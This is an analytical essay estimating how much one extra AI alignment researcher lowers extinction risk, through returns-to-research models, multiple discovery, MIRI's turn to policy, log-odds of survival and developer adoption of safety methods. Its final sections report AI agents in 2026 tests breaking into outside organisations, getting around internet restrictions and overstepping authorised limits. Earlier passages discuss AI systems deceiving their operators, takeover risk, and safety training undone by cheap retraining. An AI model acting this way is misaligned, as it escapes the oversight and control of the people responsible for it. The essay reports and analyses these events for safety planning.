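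Assume that a problem has a fixed difficulty D. People achieve nothing until they have spent D person-years on it, and then they have solved it. Assume also that nobody has much idea of D, so that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 person-years, has more than about a 30% chance of containing it. Someone who draws these beliefs as a smooth curve on a logarithmic scale will get a wide, fairly flat hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a box. Between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y, he treats every tenfold range as equally likely. The chance of success by the time people have spent z person-years is then

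ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and every doubling of z adds the same amount to it.

If D lies somewhere between 100 and a million person-years, each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points. Now suppose that people have spent 10,000 person-years and failed. They can rule out everything below 10,000, so the chance that the next person-year brings success is

1 / (z × ln(y/z)) = 1 / (10,000 × ln 100)

or about 22 in a million. If the highest plausible difficulty were 100 million person-years instead of one million, the chance would still be 11 in a million. Someone who can't even name a highest plausible difficulty may use a Pareto distribution instead, which gives α/z, where α is a constant that depends on how quickly very high difficulties become less likely. In both cases, the chance falls in proportion to the work already done.

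People can therefore be very wrong about the difficulty without changing the answer much. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the example of an ordinary problem where doubling the resources solves an expected 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to get equally far. But this only covers uncertainty about how much work a problem takes. The problem may also have no solution, or a solution may not reduce the risk. If there is a 1% chance that alignment research can affect the outcome at all, every figure above shrinks by a factor of 100.

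The box also fails when people know something about the difficulty. When COVID-19 appeared, people could see that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not produce and distribute a vaccine, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might help a great deal. If a problem includes 1,000 person-years of predictable work, nobody will solve it before that work is done. The argument also counts total effort but not serial time.

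#### A field with many problems

Alignment may be many problems instead of one, and Cotton-Barratt makes a separate argument for that case. The argument assumes that the problems range in difficulty over several powers of ten, with about as many in each tenfold range, and that harder problems are no more useful to solve. If researchers solve the easiest first, each tenfold range takes ten times as much work as the one before and brings the same benefit, so returns are again logarithmic.

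He found a similar pattern when people work on all the problems at once, though the returns fall more slowly. In one example, he used 100 problems of equal value, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were logarithmic, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort would halve the value of an extra unit. In the example, it fell only by a factor of 1.4.

Some historical evidence supports logarithmic returns to research. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries had come at a steady pace while the resources spent on science grew exponentially. As Cotton-Barratt points out, logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, and new drug approvals in the United States followed it too. But he expects higher returns early in a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total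 number of contributors in mature fields and with its square root in young ones.

Suppose the 1,100 people in alignment, a young field, have lowered the risk by 12 percentage points, as the logarithmic model estimates. If returns instead grow with the square root of the number of people, one more person averts 55 microdooms rather than 16. Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes how this can happen when some lines of inquiry are far more promising than others and people can tell which are best. They pursue those first, so the later ones add very little.

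Cotton-Barratt's argument for a whole field excludes cases where one discovery matters far more than the rest. If people survive only with a complete solution, the version of the argument for a single problem fits alignment better, and solving half the problems may not help at all.

### How much sooner a solution comes

If a problem is solvable, somebody will probably solve it eventually, so extra work mostly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt estimates the benefit from the size of the field when the solution comes. If 1,100 people are working on it by then, one extra person-year brings the solution forward by 1/1,100 of a year, or about eight hours.

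For fusion power, he multiplies the time gained by the yearly benefit. The simplest version of his formula for the benefit of an extra dollar is

B × p / (R × ln(y/z))

where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y. With rough guesses of $1,000 billion for B, $5 billion for R, and a 50% chance of success by the time people have spent a hundred times as much as so far, each extra dollar brings about $22 of benefit.

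This formula suits a discovery that people will use year after year. Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for someone who wants to break a cipher to read one message and doesn't expect to use the method again. Alignment is similar in that a solution that comes too late is worth nothing. Finding a solution eight hours sooner helps only if the deadline falls within those eight hours.

Suppose that a solution is equally likely to come at any time in the next 50 years and, independently, superintelligence at any time in the next 20. The chance that the solution comes first is 20%. Bringing the solution forward by a year raises this to 22%, so bringing it forward by eight hours adds about 18 millionths. If humanity's survival depends entirely on whether the solution comes first, one person-year of work, which saves those eight hours, averts about 18 microdooms. The figure falls if the field grows,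 because each person-year then saves less time.

The same reasoning applies to a larger gain. Suppose that ten researchers produce a solution in 2032 that would otherwise have come in 2034.

| When someone expects superintelligence | Chance that the two years decide the outcome |
|---|---|
| Certainly before 2032 | 0% |
| Equally likely in any year from 2028 to 2037 | 20% |
| Equally likely in any year from 2030 to 2069 | 5% |

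Most results are only parts of a solution. Getting one of them two years sooner brings the whole solution forward by two years only if everything else was waiting for it.

These calculations assume that nobody else changes plans. In practice, ten newcomers might show funders that a topic is promising and draw in more people, or take posts that others would have filled. If they solve the problem, the people who would have solved it later can work on something else instead. Cotton-Barratt thought this last benefit would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two.

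### Discoveries that others would have made

How much sooner one researcher produces a result depends on how close other people are to it. Historians and sociologists have long collected cases of multiple discovery. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines this as two or more people independently, and often simultaneously, producing a similar theory, model or invention. For example, Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 cases, according to lecture slides by the economist Carolyn Stein.

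Merton suspected that every discovery would have had several discoverers if the first had not settled the matter. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his view that discoveries made only once are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". He pointed to the physicist Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death and were made independently by other people.

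A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. People also disagree about what belongs on it. As INSEAD Knowledge notes, two people may reach the same idea in different ways and describe it in different words.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that chance could explain much of the pattern. Suppose, for example, that the number of people who make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, with an average of one. Then nobody makes 37% of the possible discoveries, one person makes another 37%, and several people make the remaining 26%. Someone who makes one of these discoveries has a 37% chance of being the only person who does.

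Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big, and less common for the rest. A newcomer who chooses the most obviously important question in alignment may therefore add little, since other people will probably choose it too.

#### Races to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how often scientists are close behind one another. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database keeps each shape hidden until about the time of publication. They counted a race when teams independently deposited the same shape before either version became public. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of 67,297 projects.

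The 822 scientists surveyed put the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication at 27%, but in the data it was 3%.

These low figures count only close races, so other researchers could still have done some of the remaining 95% of the work. A deposited structure usually becomes public within two to six months, so a rival a year behind would not be counted, even though they would soon have produced the same result. The field is also unusual because each protein has one right answer and many people know how to look for it. Alignment theorists often disagree about what the question is, so they may be less likely to duplicate each other's work exactly.

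Some of a team's work is still useful when it loses a race. Teams that lost before depositing anything took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost after depositing. The first group tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does, and could use the winners' findings.

#### Discoveries far ahead of their time

Wentworth thinks researchers who want to make a difference should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* (2024), he gave Claude Shannon's theory of information as an example, because the closest earlier work he knew of was 20 years old and lacked the main ideas. He also proposed special relativity, but that example is weaker than he thought. He recalled that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the mathematics 20 years before Einstein explained what it meant, but Lorentz published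 nearly complete equations in 1904 and Poincaré corrected them in 1905, the year of Einstein's paper.

It is hard to prove that a discovery was far ahead of its time. If other scientists accept it at once, the field may have been ready for it, and rivals may have stopped working on it as soon as they heard the news. If they ignore it, it may have no effect. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and others rediscovered them in 1900. He was more than 30 years ahead, but biology gained little because hardly anyone used his work in the meantime.

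Antonie van Leeuwenhoek is a better case. He built microscopes that could show microorganisms and kept his lens-making method secret, and other lens makers took decades to catch up. By contrast, James Watson and Francis Crick believed that rivals were only months, or perhaps a year, from finding the structure of DNA. Edward Lorenz noticed chaos in a computer simulation in 1961, but many more people ran simulations in the following decades, so somebody else would probably have noticed it soon.

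In agent foundations, Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, led the discovery of logical induction, a way for a computer to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. A reader who knew the earlier work judged that nobody else had been close. This supports the idea that a newcomer to a tiny field can find something others would have missed for years, but it doesn't show that logical induction made a superintelligence any safer.

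A small lead can also matter if important discoveries have to come in order. Another reader imagined a field that makes one important discovery a year, each depending on the last. Someone who made the 2025 discovery in 2024 would bring every later one forward by a year. In alignment, that would help most with Soares's long pieces of research.

Estimates that credit people with everything they produce, as the Pareto model does, therefore need a large discount. The logarithmic model does not need this discount because it already estimates the effect of adding one person while everyone else keeps working.

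### Small probabilities that nobody can test

An effect of sixteen in a million is too small to observe. The world will either survive or not, and nobody will learn afterwards whether a particular researcher changed the odds. Some people conclude that such numbers should not guide career choices.

They have good reason to distrust the larger calculations. One reader of the 2023 models combined the median of 31 microdooms with an estimate that 10³⁶ people could eventually live in the Milky Way, and calculated that each second of a median researcher's work was worth about 10²² future lives. The reader didn't believe this result, because most research has little value, other people would have done some of it anyway, and its influence fades.

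High estimates also tend to be too high. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take expected values literally, even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose that comparable careers avert 10 microdooms on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that someone estimates 100 for a particular career with an error of 30. If both follow bell curves, the best guess is a weighted average in which the new estimate gets only a tenth of the weight:

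0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19

*Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* (Thrasymachus, 2014) gives a geometric method for working out how far an estimate should regress toward the average. This is difficult for alignment because nobody has a record of comparable careers from which to calculate that average. A high estimate should regress less if the true values are heavy-tailed.

Defenders can make their case without counting the 10³⁶ future people. With about eight billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 of them in expectation. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $5,000. If a 20-year career costs $200,000 a year, donating that $4 million to those charities instead would save about 800 lives, as many as averting a tenth of a microdoom. In the logarithmic model with 1,100 people, a career in AI safety saves more lives than that donation if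 a field of ideal size would lower the risk by at least 0.13 percentage points.

The disagreement is therefore about whether 0.13 points is plausible. That number would be someone's judgement, whereas GiveWell's figures are based on randomised trials. But a person who refuses to make that judgement still has to choose a career, and choosing one outside alignment research is in effect a bet that the true figure is lower.

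A small share of a large, well-supported effect is a good reason to act, even if each person's probability of making the difference is tiny. If 1,100 people together lower the risk by several percentage points, most people would want them to do it, even though no single member makes much difference. The stronger objection is that nobody has shown that this combined effect exists.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

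Some people think safety research may raise the risk, whereas we have assumed so far that an extra researcher lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the biggest effects of worrying about AI risk was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up AI in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, made chatbots much more useful, and people in the field still argue about whether that did more good than harm.

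Research can do harm in other ways. If it fixes the visible faults of weak systems, people may get fewer warnings about strong ones. If it makes a company's leaders feel safe, they may release a system they would otherwise have held back. Researchers may overlook such effects because they have reasons to speak well of their field and possible employers. They also gain from publishing striking results, even when those results would help someone build a more dangerous system.

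The person who made the earlier estimate of an AI safety career first wrote that these harms seemed unlikely to outweigh the benefits. After a reader raised several of them, the author revised the passage to say that the harms could outweigh the benefits, but only if they were very large, and that people should try to foresee them.

On the earlier assumptions, one extra person-year of safety research brings a solution forward by about eight hours. If the same work brings superintelligence forward by more than that, it reduces the chance that the solution comes first. Suppose 50,000 people (an invented number) work on making AI more capable. One more person-year of their work would bring superintelligence forward by about ten minutes. An ordinary safety researcher whose work helps AI companies as much as an ordinary engineer's does would therefore still do much more good than harm.

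But the average doesn't show the effect of rare discoveries. If each year of safety work carries a 1% chance of a discovery that brings superintelligence forward by a month, the expected loss is more than seven hours, which cancels almost the whole gain. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is about 45 minutes. So whether the net effect is a gain or a loss depends mostly on how likely a researcher is to find something that companies badly want.

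The risk that alignment research speeds up AI depends on the topic. Methods that make today's models follow instructions better are immediately useful to companies, while a theorem about what it means for a mind to have goals probably isn't. Someone who joins agent foundations is therefore less likely to speed up AI in the next few years. The risk could grow if the theory succeeds, since people who understood minds well enough to align them might also know how to build more capable ones.

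## Why a technical result might leave the outcome unchanged

A correct alignment method protects nobody until developers use it. If ten newcomers are to change the outcome by finding one, four things have to happen:

- The group finds something that would otherwise come too late.
- Other people recognise in time that it works.
- The leading developers use it.
- The outcome depends on it, meaning that humanity survives with it and would not have survived without it.

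If the probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance that the group makes the difference is the product of all four. With purely illustrative numbers,

5% × 50% × 40% × 30% = 0.3%

or 3,000 microdooms for the whole group. That is 300 each, six times the rough guess of 1 in 20,000 for one more person that Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, gave in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*.

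The numbers in this table are invented too. Doubling any of the four probabilities doubles the result, but some have more room to rise. The 0.3% would become 0.75% if developers were certain to use whatever works, and 6% if the group were certain to find something. People disagree about which step is close to hopeless.

| What someone believes | Group finds it | Others recognise it | Developers use it | Outcome depends on it | Microdooms |
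|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is extremely hard and companies are reckless | 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 90% | 18 |
| The science is manageable but companies are careless | 10% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 3,600 |
| Current methods are almost good enough | 20% | 80% | 90% | 0.1% | 144 |

People with the first view can agree with people with the third that ten researchers barely matter, while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Someone with the second view should think research is worthwhile, but might do even more good by getting companies to use what researchers already know, because raising that 20% to 60% would triple the result.

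The product also leaves out the harm the group could do. Suppose the group has a 2% chance of producing a method that looks right but isn't, that developers would use it 40% of the time, and that in a tenth of those cases it would lead them to build a lethal system they otherwise wouldn't have built. That adds 800 microdooms of risk and cancels about a quarter of the original 3,000.

### The case that a few researchers barely matter

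In 2022, Yudkowsky described how a real research result could change nothing. He imagined that interpretability research, at its rate of progress then, would at best let someone at DeepMind warn that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. In his scenario, the managers ask what to do and nobody knows, because people can detect a bad plan without knowing how to build a system that doesn't have one. The warning is uncertain and rivals are close behind, so the managers carry on. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic stopped, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

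Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that safety has to hold for every superintelligence that anyone builds. Suppose five companies can build one, and each has an independent 80% chance of using the researchers' safety method. The chance that all five use it is only about 33%, and adding a sixth company lowers the chance that all of them do to about 26%.

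People can also undo a safety method after a company has applied it. Nielsen (2026) cites in *Which Future?* a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model and made it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Even a system nobody has tampered with can do enormous damage if it obeys someone who wants to cause it. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence confers, whether or not it escapes human control.

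A sceptic can add that ten people would first have to find something that hundreds of other researchers and many AI agents had missed, and then convince others of it without a decisive test. If each of the four steps has a 10% chance, the combined chance is 0.01%, or 100 microdooms for the group.

This argument strongly supports the claim that ten people barely change the odds. It gives less support to the claim that they should do something else, because 10 microdooms each is still large compared with the per-person estimates. The sceptic's method also tends to produce small numbers, since anyone can make a story look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, and a finding may matter in several ways.

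### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's change of strategy

The best-known group to give up on this chain is MIRI, which had worked on alignment longer than almost anyone. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on.

MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, and from 2017 on research that involved more engineering. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed".

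Bourgon says MIRI turned to policy mainly because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until AGI.

MIRI also had more hope that governments would act. Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum that year by asking everyone present for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he knew of no plan with a better chance.

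By May 2024 MIRI had a blunter objective, which Duleba (2024) described in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. MIRI had said in its April newsletter that it was still supporting several technical research programmes.

One contributor to the January announcement argued in a dissenting footnote that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should aim its technical arguments at regulators, government science advisers and decision-makers in AI companies. On this view, researchers can also help with the later steps of the chain by giving officials a reason to require safety measures and a way to check them. A reader objected more strongly that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would put people off technical research.

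MIRI's decision is evidence that its own research was not going well enough, but it is weaker evidence about other people's research. Christiano has argued that society has put very little effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

#### The proposed agreement

MIRI's governance researchers later described how a halt could work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the total number of calculations used to train an AI.

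| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No restriction |

The ban would cover systems like some that already exist, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Better algorithms can produce a more capable system with the same number of calculations, so the agreement would also restrict some research. Anyone could own the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, but larger collections would have to be in facilities that inspectors monitor.

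The proposal explains why one company or country cannot make a pause work by itself. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI's researchers believe the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it today, but admit the political will does not exist.

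Alignment research would still be needed during a halt, because the agreement is meant to last, possibly for decades, until people can build superintelligence safely. A halt would also make the first step of the chain much more likely, because far fewer results would come too late. The ten newcomers could therefore be valuable during a halt even if they would be nearly useless otherwise.

### Whether the outcome is already settled

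Some people suspect humanity's fate is already so nearly fixed that no small group could change it. Soares made an argument of this kind in 2024, in a forum exchange about whether surviving versions of humanity might give a hostile AI something in exchange for sparing ours.

The exchange relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome that quantum chance allows happens in some branch of history. Soares argued that if the people in one branch come nowhere near solving alignment, almost all the branches that split off shortly before will fail too, because a few atoms moving differently would not give those people the knowledge they lacked. He guessed that people killed by such a failure would have surviving versions in far less than 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches (about one in 38 billion trillion).

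His critics asked why, if he believed this, he worked on AI safety instead of buying malaria nets. One critic listed chance events that might still change the outcome. A war could destroy Taiwan's chip factories, or the president of El Salvador could be persuaded to legalise experiments to create genetically enhanced babies.

Another participant illustrated the argument with numbers. If Soares's whole life lowers the chance of an AI takeover by only one in 10 billion, then the tiny physical accidents that determined whether his parents had him or a different child changed the odds by that amount. If a change in the weather spares him an illness and gives him one extra week of work in a 20-year career, that changes the odds by about one in 10 trillion, which is still almost four billion times 2⁻⁷⁵.

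Soares replied that he had chosen 2⁻⁷⁵ because it was roughly the share at which survivors could still buy one star for the dead, not as an estimate of humanity's chances today. He had been talking about people in their last moments, when the machines were already coming for them. For the present, he guessed that more than 75 quantum events would have to go differently to rescue a doomed world, but had not thought about it in detail. He agreed that the chance was much higher in some worlds he considered plausible.

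He also said that physics may already have made the outcome close to certain, but that nobody knows which outcome it is, because nobody can tell how the public will respond to arguments or how sensibly governments will act. Similarly, a doctor can be sure that an infection is either easy to cure or incurable without knowing which. Giving the drug still makes sense, because a patient with the curable kind will recover only if treated.

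The critics' examples make it hard to believe that the outcome is already fixed. But they mostly show that accidents can change it, and an accident can do harm as easily as good. The useful question for the ten newcomers is how likely their particular work is to make a difference.

### Yudkowsky's proposal to count log-odds

In a post on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that people should judge their actions by how much they raise humanity's log-odds of survival. A colleague later explained, with his approval, that the post's title and one of its answers were April Fools' jokes but the rest was serious.

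Yudkowsky worried that people who think the chance of survival is close to zero would lose motivation, because doubling that chance still leaves it close to zero. On the log-odds scale, the same doubling is a full step, and he called each such step a unit of "dignity".

| Chance of survival | Odds | Doubled odds | New chance | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2.0% | 9,800 |
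| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% | 81,800 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 166,700 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% | 47,400 |

For someone who thinks survival is unlikely, the scale gives early work proper credit. Starting from a 1% chance of survival, doubling the odds seven times raises the chance to 56%. The first doubling adds one percentage point and the seventh adds 17, but the seventh adds that much only because of the other six. If seven groups each double the odds, it makes little sense to say that the last group did 17 times as much good as the first.

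If, as a pessimist might expect, no further doublings follow, the first group has added only about one percentage point to the chance of survival, and the log-odds scale doesn't make that point worth any more. But 9,800 microdooms would still be an extraordinary achievement for ten people, more than three times the illustrative 3,000.

Optimists have less use for the scale, because they can see the gains in ordinary percentages. If the chance of survival is 90%, doubling the odds cuts the risk from 10% to 5.3%. The same step adds the most percentage points for someone who thinks the chance is near 50%. Yudkowsky said he had worked hardest when he believed the odds were about even, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

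Measuring the chance of survival in log-odds doesn't change which of two plans is better, because the plan with the higher probability of survival also has the higher log-odds. But when a plan's effect is uncertain, people can choose wrongly if they average the log-odds of its possible results instead of averaging the probabilities and then converting. Suppose the chance of survival is 10%, and a gamble is equally likely to raise it to 40% or lower it to 1%. The gamble brings the overall chance to 20.5%, so it beats a safe plan that brings it to 15%. Someone who averages the log-odds of the two results would get −2.5, which is lower than the starting −2.2, and would reject the gamble.

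The scale is therefore mainly a way of staying motivated. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes the proposal as replacing an outcome that people either reach or don't with a quantity that anyone can increase a little. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log-odds, but calls talk of dying demotivating. Its title refers to card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win a player the game.

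Yudkowsky also used the idea to warn against wishful planning. Some people reason that everyone is doomed unless alignment turns out to be easy, so they may as well assume it is. He objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption. If each has a 10% chance of being true, someone who makes three is planning for a world that has a 0.1% chance of being real.

### Christiano, Nielsen and the case for an open outcome

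Christiano accepted this part of Yudkowsky's argument. In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that even if alignment is easy, people who assume so will probably guess wrongly about what makes it easy. He thought maximising log-odds was a better way to benefit from lucky breaks.

His main disagreement was about how much people can learn before the first try that could kill everyone. He agreed that they have to get that try right, but expected them to learn a lot beforehand from small models of alignment failures and from ordinary trial and error. He also expected AI systems to greatly speed up alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous, and thought that in almost every field, checking research is much easier than producing it.

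Christiano was far less hopeful about institutions. He thought companies could build AGI without solving alignment, because a product can be valuable without being aligned. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would meet a challenge of this size, and its response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence. He therefore holds something like the second view in the first table, with fairly good odds for the early steps and poor odds for the step where companies have to act.

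He added that there can be several separate routes to survival. A company might adopt the ten newcomers' result, a regulator might require it, or it might help convince governments to stop. If each route had an independent 0.3% chance of making the difference, the total would be about 0.9%, so multiplying the steps of only one route underestimates the group's chance.

The target may also be smaller than a complete solution. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that people might only need to align an AI well enough to trust it with research tasks that take an expert about a year. That AI would help build a slightly better one, and so on. The essay concludes that the known arguments are compatible with any chance of AI takeover from 10% to 90%. A reader objected that this plan assumes the hard part, since people can train the first AI only on work they can judge. If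 the essay is right, ten people have a better chance of finding something that matters, but companies might also align such an AI without them.

Nielsen objects to the idea of a "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. He was frustrated to hear people at AI companies quote such probabilities as if their own decisions could not change them. He also thinks pessimists easily confuse not knowing a solution with there being none. For example, in the 1970s and 1980s many people thought overpopulation would bring disaster, but urbanisation, birth control and better farming mostly prevented it, which few people had predicted.

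*Which Future?* also rejects the view that technology follows a fixed path. The number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never invent most of them, so ideas and institutions affect which ones exist. It points out that at least twice, one person prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. The Soviet officers Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov each refused to go along with what looked like a reason to launch.

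These examples show that one person can matter a great deal, but both men happened to have authority at the decisive moment, which ten theorists outside the AI companies would not have. A model that may fit the theorists better comes from a 1955 essay by John von Neumann, which Nielsen (2024) draws on in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. Von Neumann thought safety from dangerous technology could come only from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". If he was right, no single result will save humanity, but many people can each improve one of the decisions.

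In *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI says that people working on catastrophic AI risks should mostly assume they are in a "tightrope" scenario, where humanity is neither certain to be safe nor certain to be doomed, and their work can make a difference.

Planning for a case doesn't require believing that it is likely, so this need not be the wishful planning that Yudkowsky and Christiano warned against. Suppose there is a 60% chance that humanity is doomed whatever the group does, a 30% chance that it is safe, and a 10% chance that the outcome is open. If the group raises the chance of survival by 3 percentage points in the open case, it raises the overall chance by 0.3 points. If the open case has only a 1% chance, the overall gain is 0.03 points. The best alignment project is the same either way, but someone choosing between alignment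 and malaria nets has to use the overall gain.

### Methods that large developers adopted

A handful of people can change how a whole industry trains its systems. The clearest example of developers adopting a safety method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people judge, about 900 times, which of two attempts looked better. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT five years later, and the other large developers also use versions of it.

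The example is less encouraging about the rest of the chain. Companies had a commercial reason to use the method, because it made chatbots far more useful. Nielsen thinks without such work, AI would still get only minor mentions on page 19 of The New York Times. Few alignment researchers expect the method to control a superintelligence, so a result can easily pass the third step and still fail the fourth. The five-year gap also suggests that research finished just before AGI arrives may be adopted too late, although developers now move faster.

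In 2023 the nonprofit now called METR, a small group outside the AI companies, helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy. In such a policy, a company says in advance what safeguards each dangerous ability would require, and promises to pause if it lacks those safeguards. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months.

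These policies had little commercial value, so their adoption is better evidence that companies will sometimes listen. But a company can also withdraw a promise that hurts its business. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

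### What the pauses of 2026 changed

Later that year the leading developers stopped some of their work anyway. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

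In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

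These decisions count against Yudkowsky's story from 2022, because managers stopped after receiving a warning, even though rivals were close behind. Anyone who thought there was almost no chance of companies acting on safety findings should raise that estimate.

But the warnings were unusually clear. In most of these cases an agent had already broken into or out of something, so nobody had to trust a theory about its hidden goals. The summer pauses lasted only weeks. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its most dangerous abilities, two days after naming it the first model to reach the company's "critical" level of cyber risk. Fixing a visible fault is much cheaper for a company than spending a year changing how it trains its systems because some theorists think the present method will fail later.

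Suppose the pauses raise the chance that developers use a finding from 40% to 60% if using it delays them by a few weeks, but the chance is only 10% if it delays them by a year. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the ten newcomers avert 4,500 microdooms in the first case and 750 in the second. They could improve their chances by finding ways to apply their ideas with less delay, or by showing the danger in an experiment that managers can't easily dismiss.

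The companies' new commitments may help outsiders see whether a company is ignoring a relevant result. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies also signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

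None of these commitments requires a company to accept a long delay while its competitors continue. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. These steps might eventually make a joint halt easier, but the two countries did not agree to slow down.
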